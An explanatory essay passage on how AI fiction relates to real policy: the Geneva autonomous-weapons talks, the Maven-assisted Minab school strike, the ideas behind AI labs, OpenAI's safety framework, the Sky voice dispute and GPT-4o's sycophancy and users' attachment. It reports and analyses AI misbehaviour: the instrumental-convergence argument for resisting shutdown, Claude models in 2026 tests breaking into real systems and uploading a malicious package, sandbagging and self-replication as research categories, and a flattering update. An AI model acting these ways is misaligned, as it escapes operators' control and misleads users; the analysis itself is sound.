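The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the group of governmental experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

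Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened over the final night. At about 2 a.m., a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but JURIST also describes opposition from Russia and the United States. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

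The image of the Terminator may have helped persuade 98 governments to consider a treaty, but it does little to explain why they didn't get one. Two major military powers wanted to keep their options open, and the consensus rule let them block one.

### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the software company Palantir. It combines and analyses intelligence from many sources, then recommends targets to officers, who make the decision. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. By the end of the first month, the total was 13,000.

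On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline mentions only AI. So does the headline of a French article about the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, although its text says that the errors and the excessive use of Maven "contributed" to the strike.

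A Chinese summary of the American reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives more detail on what went wrong. Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets.

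Palantir's spokesperson told reporters that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. The company has also said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That may be true in the sense that the program worked as designed. But if some officers believed the software was checking the data, and Palantir did not consider that its job, then possibly nobody was checking the data.

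Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models at the time. According to a June 2026 report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

Much of this account still relies on unnamed officials. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026),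 but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed an entry already in the database.

The main error is also older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building using old maps, and nobody had entered the embassy's new address in the military's databases. Maven may have made this kind of mistake more likely by letting officers approve targets faster than they could check them. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, and that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

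### Did the image hide decision-support systems?

Three years before the war, Reynolds warned that talk of Terminators could mask more mundane uses of AI in war, such as data analysis and decision support, and gave Maven as an example. The strike on Minab fits that warning. As far as anyone has reported, people chose the target and ordered the attack, so neither Directive 3000.09's special review nor a ban on weapons that act without human intervention would have prevented it. Amodei's point that a human makes the final decision addresses the fear of a machine that kills on its own, but it is less reassuring when the human may have been relying on the machine to notice an error.

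But Reynolds shows that officials used the image, not that they would have paid more attention to decision support without it. The gap in the rules has simpler explanations. The convention in Geneva regulates weapons, and Maven is software that people use before they fire one. Governments also have a strong military interest in choosing targets faster, and might have resisted limits on such software even if The Terminator had never been made.

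The Pentagon could hardly have had Project Maven in mind when it issued the 2012 directive, because it started the project only in 2017. Maven was at first meant to help analysts search through drone video. After the project became public, thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against the company's work on it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees were protesting against software that analysed images, not an armed robot.

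Campaigners had raised the wider issue even earlier, at the 2014 meeting, when they called for "meaningful human control" over all targeting decisions. That call is broad enough to cover the case of an officer who approves a computer's suggestion without time to check it. But their main demand was a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and governments could argue at length over what "meaningful" meant. After the 2026 conference, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, named "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already in use on the battlefield.

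The image probably helped the campaign get press coverage. Carpenter says she gathered from campaigners that the name was always meant more to engage the media than to sway opinion, and that it seemed to have worked. But the same associations had earlier led disarmament groups to refuse the scientists' request for help, so the overall effect on the treaty effort is unclear. Campaigners also paid attention to human oversight of targeting, and journalists covered Maven, which weakens the case that the image crowded out other concerns. The formal negotiations, however, have stayed focused on weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

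## Rogue superintelligence and the founding of AI labs

People who warn about rogue superintelligence have had much the same trouble with the Terminator as campaigners against autonomous weapons have. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. They fear that one could pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody could stop it. This fear helped lead to the founding of OpenAI and helped DeepMind get its first large investor. The founders got some of it from science fiction, but essays and philosophical arguments seem to have influenced them more.

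### From Good to Vinge

I. J. Good, who later advised Kubrick on *2001*, wrote in 1959 about an explosion of machine-designed machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophe, quotes his prediction that the result could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), sounds more enthusiastic and begins by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

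By 1970 Good was explaining why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. In notes from 1998, which the writer James Barrat later quoted, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction".

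Good knew that novelists had reached some of these ideas first. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to protect people from harm take over every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program improves itself, gathers computing resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser includes both in his timeline alongside technical papers. He concludes that the ideas developed gradually as they passed from person to person, which is close to Merton's view of discovery. The timeline gives publication dates but rarely shows whether one writer had read another.

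Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, wrote both science fiction, including the novella "True Names" (1981), and nonfiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the "Singularity" to a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. He used the term for the point at which machines or enhanced humans become more intelligent than people are now, after which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

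In the essay, Vinge considers two ways of controlling such a machine and rejects both. The first is to lock it up. He asks readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who Vinge thought would surely find a way out. The second is to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous versions without them. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, but thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban would only let somebody else get there first.

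Vinge suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the problem, because they had to invent specific futures and increasingly found "an opaque wall across the future". He was using fiction partly to forecast, and he learned something when it failed. He still credited the central idea to Good and quoted his definition at length. Surprisingly, given that he was a novelist, he left out Good's remark about taking science fiction seriously.

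*Go read some Vernor Vinge* credits Vinge with the basis of nearly all current thinking about the Singularity. This understates the contributions of I. J. Good and of Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. However, Vinge's effect on one reader is unusually well documented.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the first labs

Eliezer Yudkowsky became the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes how, as a teenager, he read in a collection of Vinge's stories that history would reach "a kind of singularity". He thought Vinge was right, and his next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

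This recollection is better evidence than most that technologists offer, because Yudkowsky wrote it about two years after the event, had no product to promote, and named the page. But the sentence that struck him came from Vinge's commentary on his own stories, not from a story. It also made him hopeful at first, and he was sure that the "Powers", Vinge's name for superintelligent beings in one of his novels, would be ethical and would let him join them. By 1998 he thought they might take people apart for their atoms simply because it was efficient, but he still wanted to reach the Singularity. He helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligent machine, and over the next few years he turned to the problem of making one safe.

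The philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in some of the same discussions. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published first came up on a mailing list for "extropians", who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these ideas into a long philosophical argument. He was wary of films, and pointed out in 2002 that they almost never show humanity dying out suddenly, since heroes fighting off robots are more fun to watch.

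These writers had a traceable effect on the companies. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing him, since Yudkowsky wants such companies to stop, but Altman's blog from the time also ties OpenAI to Bostrom's argument more firmly than to any film. In February 2015, ten months before he and his co-founders announced OpenAI, Altman wrote there that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book and added that a machine need not be the "inherently evil sci-fi version" to kill everyone.

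### What Hassabis and Musk say about fiction

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks more warmly of novels. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said he "probably" read too much science fiction as a teenager. He then mentioned *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a nonfiction book about minds and logic, and biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman, so fiction was one influence among several. His plan for DeepMind in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and applying it mainly to science and medicine.

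He has praised Iain M. Banks more than any other novelist, describing Banks's Culture series as formative and as the best picture he knows of a good future after AGI. In the Culture, vastly intelligent machines called Minds protect the citizens and run the whole economy, while most people live in leisure. UnHerd (2019) calls the humans "bit-players" and says that whether this is a utopia depends on one's perspective.

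Hassabis's hopes resemble Banks's Culture novels. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he described a future of "maximum human flourishing" with cheap energy and travel to the stars. But he also said people must "stay in charge" of advanced systems, and in the Culture they are not. He seems to have taken the abundance from the novels but not the rule by AIs that produces it. Asked about the worst case, he said science fiction had covered it a lot, then named two risks: bad actors misusing AI and people losing control of it. Referring to fiction let him avoid describing the catastrophe. When the interviewer pressed him, he talked about people using AI to find toxins.

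Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, also admires Banks and named SpaceX's landing platforms after ships in his Culture novels. VICE's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci Fi* points out that the Culture looks a lot like the AI-run society Musk has warned about.

On 28 April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and said he wanted to avoid a "Terminator" outcome and reach one like *Star Trek*. However, he said "the reason OpenAI exists" was an insult from the Google co-founder Larry Page, who in 2015 had predicted that AI would bring utopia and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

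Musk's testimony in his own lawsuit is weak evidence of what he was thinking eleven years earlier. He was asking for more than $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, and his case was stronger if the founders had set out to protect humanity. He also owned a competing company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. The court never settled which account was right. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground.

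Musk was already making the comparison years before the trial. He mentioned *The Terminator* in a June 2014 CNBC interview about the dangers of AI, and that August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. Emails made public in the lawsuit reveal more about the decision to found OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Vinge had made nearly the same argument in 1993. A film about killer machines gives people a reason to fear AI, but that fear alone doesn't lead them to build it. OpenAI's founders seem to have also believed that somebody else would build it anyway.

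### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI itself. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces that goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym in the title. These include transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share people, funders and a vision of radically improved beings that descends from twentieth-century eugenics. They say that companies promise utopia and warn of extinction to present themselves as humanity's protectors, while avoiding responsibility for harms such as biased systems and exploited workers.

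The history of the labs supports part of Gebru and Torres's argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came out of the extropian circle, and their ideas reached the labs' founders. The link to eugenics is harder to use against the labs today, because people can inherit a goal without the beliefs of those who first held it. The paper also contains an objection that doesn't depend on where the labs' ideas came from. Engineers normally test a product against the tasks it is meant to perform. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything, so companies should build systems with a defined purpose instead. The testing problem is a serious difficulty for anyone who promises a safe AGI.

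In an interview, *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* (Kane, August 2026), the historian mainly complains that robot apocalypse plots skip the question of how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* describes a society in which machines govern people without their consent, and corporations with unelected owners control the machines. Lepore says that technology leaders read a lot of science fiction and read it badly. Banks is a good example for her case, because he was a socialist and the Culture has no money or companies.

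Lepore also agrees with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argued in a 2017 essay that when entrepreneurs imagine a machine pursuing one goal regardless of the harm to everyone else, they are describing their own companies. This is a good explanation of why the idea might appeal to them, but it doesn't show that a machine could not behave that way.

Lepore's complaint applies more to how people retell these films than to the films themselves. In both *Terminator 2* and *WarGames*, the audience learns who was responsible before the chase begins. A character in *Terminator 2* explains that a funding bill passed and that "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense". The government gave Skynet its power, and a private company developed the technology. In *WarGames*, the military deliberately hands over control.

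OpenAI's founders did ask who would hold the power, at least in private. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the company's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, and objected to a structure that would let Musk do the same. Their answer was better control over which company built AGI first, which Lepore would not accept.

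### Whether the fear depends on the stories

One reply to the critics is that the argument for the risk does not depend on the stories. Yudkowsky has insisted on this for longer than most, warning since 2007 against "generalizing from fictional evidence". A forecaster can give several outcomes and a probability for each, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill in the details. If a discussion begins with whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, people have already picked out one specific outcome without evidence. They may not believe the film, but they treat it as something that once happened somewhere. Yudkowsky noticed himself doing this when he defended the abilities of a character in a Vinge novel as if the man were real.

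A film in which AI kills everyone is not evidence for or against the prediction that AI will do so. Critics have applied Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence to his own work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), for relying on parables and devoting one of its three parts to a fictional AI called Sable. A story can legitimately illustrate an argument, but Yudkowsky's essay gives reasons to worry that readers will remember Sable as if it were a real case.

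The next step is the argument that Bostrom and others call instrumental convergence. A system that can plan will usually be more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and has more money, computing power or other resources. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success while it is running and a 5 per cent chance if someone shuts it down, any action that makes a shutdown 10 percentage points less likely raises its overall chance of success by 8.5 points. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to cure a disease or to make paperclips, so the system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without hating anyone or valuing its own life.

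skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this is roughly the plot of *The Terminator*. People who reject the comparison often say that real AI would not develop a loathing for humanity, but Skynet doesn't either. It attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the sequel because they try to pull the plug. HAL's motive in *2001* is similar, since disconnecting it would endanger the mission. On this view the film gets the motive about right, and goes wrong mainly in giving humans a fair fight. The resemblance makes the argument easier to explain, though it adds nothing to its truth.

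The argument applies only to systems that pursue a goal across many situations, and developers do not have to build those. Training may also give a model an aversion to resisting its operators that outweighs any advantage, and a model with a small, short task may have little to gain from extra resources. "Most goals" in the argument means most conceivable goals, which may be quite unlike the ones companies train into their models. Finding out whether real systems behave this way requires testing them.

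Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

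These incidents show models causing harm that their operators did not intend, so critics can no longer dismiss such harm as science fiction. They are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the testers had asked the models to attack something and people had made the configuration error. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and nothing in its account suggests that the models were trying to avoid a shutdown or gather resources for later. The closest fictional parallel is probably WOPR, which could not tell a game from a war, rather than Skynet. Fiction may also have contributed to the incidents, if the models learned some of their conduct from rogue-AI stories in their training data.

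### What the safety frameworks track

If the uprising archetype had decided which risks the labs noticed, their safety frameworks should show it. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's version of April 2025, the Preparedness Framework, has three "tracked categories":

| Category | Main danger | Who causes the harm |
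|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | A model helps someone make or use a weapon | A person |
| Cybersecurity | A model helps with attacks or carries them out | Usually a person |
| AI self-improvement | AI speeds up AI research faster than safeguards can keep up | The developer or the AI system |

Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. It reaches "Critical" if it could create entirely new routes to severe harm, which requires sufficient safeguards during development as well. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

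The third category tests for the intelligence explosion Good described. A model counts as High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It counts as Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This category is the clearest trace in OpenAI's policy of the line of thought that ran from Good through Vinge and Bostrom to the company's founders. But the idea comes from a technical paper, although novelists also used it, and the test does not cover machines turning on people.

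The other two categories fit the archetype badly. In a biological attack, the AI does what its user wants, and the user is the danger. The same is true of most cyberattacks, although the 2026 incidents show that a model can also break into systems that nobody meant it to attack. Two facts explain the list better than any film does. Governments were trying to prevent biological weapons and hacking long before language models existed, and testers can measure a model's knowledge of both.

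More of the archetype appears in a second group, which OpenAI calls "research categories" and studies without setting the same firm thresholds. The five categories are a model copying itself and surviving on its own, undermining safeguards, acting independently over long periods, deliberately doing badly on tests, and nuclear and radiological risk. OpenAI therefore ranked the behaviour that most resembles a machine revolt below help with a pathogen. It did not ignore loss of control, since the framework also describes safeguards against a misaligned model, but fear of an uprising clearly did not determine how it ranked the risks.

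The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked, but the 2025 version dropped it. To stay on the list, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that it would address the problem through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A slow change in what millions of people believe would be unlikely to meet the last condition, however serious it was.

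The removal of persuasion is some evidence against the view that rogue-AI stories determined what was on the list. The machine Good described in 1970 stays in power by giving advice and having its opponents ridiculed. In early versions of the rogue-AI argument, the machine escapes through persuasion, so someone working from that tradition would have good reason to keep persuasion on the list. Google DeepMind, whose founders had read many of the same authors, instead added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, along with the risk that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct or shut it down. The two companies seem to have disagreed about what they could measure and where persuasion belonged.

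The labs' safety frameworks, like stories of rogue superintelligence, focus on large-scale disasters. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers sudden disasters with thousands of victims but leaves out diffuse harms such as biased decisions, lost jobs or emotional reliance. OpenAI tests for those separately. None of the three categories in its framework covers the danger that Brockman and Sutskever raised in 2017, that one person or company might use AGI to take control. A safety framework is perhaps a poor tool for that problem, since the company would have to test itself.

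## The film Her and OpenAI's voice assistant

In Spike Jonze's *Her*, Sam Altman's favourite film about AI, Theodore Twombly becomes emotionally reliant on an operating system, one of the harms that OpenAI's safety framework leaves out. Theodore is lonely and facing a divorce when he starts using the system, which is called Samantha and voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Samantha runs on a device in his pocket, sorts his backlog of emails, gets him a book deal and becomes his lover. Theodore eventually learns that she has been having similar conversations with hundreds of other users at once. She and the other operating systems then leave for some higher plane of existence. In the last shot, Theodore looks out at the city lights with a human friend.

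### What OpenAI's leaders said about the film

In September 2023 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, asked Altman on stage which film about AI he liked best, and Altman chose *Her*. According to the transcript, Ask More of AI's *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman*, he called the film's idea of a conversational interface "incredibly prophetic" and said it "certainly, more than a little bit, inspired us". He added that most films had assumed that dealing with an AI would mean "robots shooting us or something". When Benioff asked which parts of *Her* would never happen, Altman answered "a ton of it" without naming any.

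Altman said this eight months before anyone accused OpenAI of copying the film, so he was not responding to a controversy. He did have a product to promote, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first voices later that month. ChatGPT had been conversational in text since November 2022, and chatbots are much older than the film. According to The Conversation, a chatbot called ALICE helped inspire Jonze to write it. ALICE had the personality of a young woman, and Jonze tried it nearly a decade before the film came out. As with HAL, some of the resemblance between film and product comes from earlier research.

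Accounts conflict on how important the film was inside OpenAI. Film Stories' *Her* quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who describes Altman as "deeply obsessed" with the film and says he has presented it throughout OpenAI's history as the thing to build. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told an NPR reporter that the technology was "not based on the movie or a sci-fi story", and said she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice (*Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice*, 2024).

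Murati's statement is more relevant to the voices. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, said in The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* that Murati alone chose them, and that Altman was on a world tour during much of the casting. Altman, the film's best-known admirer at OpenAI, apparently did not choose the voices, and Murati denied using the film. However, she was answering a reporter after many people had noticed the likeness, and she had good reason to play it down.

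### The dispute over the Sky voice

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, and demonstrated it with a voice called Sky. Altman marked the launch with a one-word post, "her", as Fortune (2024) reported. A week later Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at a voice so like her own that her closest friends could not tell the difference. Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT and told her she would be "comforting to people", but she declined. He contacted her team again a few days before the launch. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice, and the company paused Sky on 19 May.

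OpenAI says it had cast Sky before Altman approached Johansson. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a casting call on 10 May 2023 drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. Casting directors narrowed these to 14, and OpenAI chose five actors, who recorded their parts in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice on 11 September. OpenAI released Sky two weeks later, before the 2024 demonstration.

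The Washington Post checked this account against documents, recordings and interviews, and found that OpenAI had hired the actress who voiced Sky months before Altman contacted Johansson. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film. In brief recordings of her first voice test, the actress sounded identical to Sky.

The voices are similar, but that does not settle who is right. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses for NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 per cent of the others, so about a dozen actresses were closer still. Casting directors looking for a warm female voice could have found one like Johansson's without intending to.

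A court would care whether OpenAI intended the resemblance. In the 1980s Ford hired an impersonator after the singer Bette Midler refused to let it use her voice in advertisements, and an appeals court ruled in her favour. A lawyer told the Post that Altman's post and his approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI. The post and the approaches are also the best evidence that the film influenced the product. The casting records make it unlikely that OpenAI set out to copy Johansson's voice, but Altman's decision to ask Johansson twice is hard to explain if he did not have *Her* in mind.

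### A warm voice that people can interrupt

Theodore and Samantha talk like two people on the telephone, and GPT-4o came close to that. It uses one neural network to both take in and produce speech, instead of several programs that pass along a transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds, about the same as a person's in conversation. Amazon's engineers had first proposed a response time of two seconds for the Echo. Users could interrupt GPT-4o, and it adapted to their tone of voice. The casting criteria included a warm, engaging and charismatic voice that "inspires trust".

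None of these features is specific enough to tie the product to the film. Any company building a talking assistant would want it to answer quickly, and a publisher casting an audiobook might use the same adjectives. The flirting is more distinctive. NPR reported that the assistant struck a "knowing, flirtatious tone" with OpenAI's employees in the demonstration. The next day Google showed its own assistant, Project Astra, which also had a female voice but was much more matter-of-fact, so the personality was not a necessary result of the technology. Murati said the tone was not preset and depended on how people talked to the model. But OpenAI had hired a film director to help develop ChatGPT's personality, and that work began long before the voice auditions.

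The director's work also shows that the team had thought about romance. Jang wanted ChatGPT to set clear boundaries if a user asked, "Will you be my girlfriend?", but to let them down gently. The director helped write a reply in which ChatGPT calls itself "a cheerleader not a participant" in romance. Film Stories argues that Altman treats *Her* as an advertisement for a product and overlooks the scenes in which crowds of people mutter into earpieces without looking at each other. This criticism seems fair of his public remarks but less fair of his staff. Still, a scripted refusal only deals with a direct proposal, and people can become attached through months of ordinary conversation without making one.

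The film is less useful as a warning about how people might lose an AI companion. Samantha leaves because she wants to, and the company that sold her to Theodore plays almost no part in the story, but a real assistant can disappear because its maker replaces it with a newer model.

### The warning in the system card

OpenAI wrote about attachment in GPT-4o's system card, the safety report it published on 8 August 2024. During early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they shared a bond with it, for example, saying "This is our last day together." That sounds like a tester about to lose access, so one of the first signs of attachment may have been sadness about losing the model.

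These cases seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It suggested that a talking model might help lonely people but damage healthy relationships, and that letting users interrupt the model at any time might affect how they treat other people. It also warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust the model too much. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had looked for actors whose voices inspired trust.

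This passage appeared in a chapter on societal impacts, and OpenAI reported no test of the risk. It did report tests of other risks from the voice. It measured how often the model refused to identify people by their voices, and it built a classifier to stop the model from speaking in unapproved voices. To study persuasion, which was still a tracked category in its safety framework, it surveyed more than 3,800 people about their political opinions and questioned participants again a week later. So OpenAI knew how to test the effects of a conversation with GPT-4o on people. A study of attachment would have needed much longer than a week, but the company could have started one.

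### The flattering update and the tests that missed it

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users instead of being candid. The company began restoring an earlier version three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It listed emotional over-reliance among the possible dangers.

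Reinforcement learning is part of the explanation. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the kinds of answers that score well become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

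A made-up example shows how training can produce a flattering assistant even if nobody at the company wants one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

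OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the change. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but it did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company reviews their ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI released the model based on the A/B test and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

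A test like that is bad at detecting emotional reliance. Someone who is becoming dependent on ChatGPT will probably rate it highly and use it more, so the early stages of the harm look like success.

OpenAI also said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much of even a year before. Such use may well have grown, but the company had described testers bonding with the same model less than nine months before the update, so it already knew of the risk.

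### Withdrawing GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. OpenAI said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance. Many users protested online, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman acknowledged that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

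The protests are good evidence that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o but poor evidence of how many, since the most upset users were the most likely to post. Some protesters just preferred the old model for their work. Users' grief also does not prove that the attachment was harmful, because people miss things that were good for them too.

The episode shows that replacing a model that encourages dependence may protect future users while hurting the people who already depend on it. OpenAI's tests of a model's replies cannot measure this problem. Longer notice would probably help, but it would also give people more time to grow attached. Restoring the model only for subscribers created another problem, because OpenAI was then earning money from some of the people who could not give it up.

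### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

On 27 October 2025, nearly fifteen months after the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who becomes exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. If ChatGPT still had the 500 million weekly users it had that April, 0.15 per cent would be about 750,000 people.

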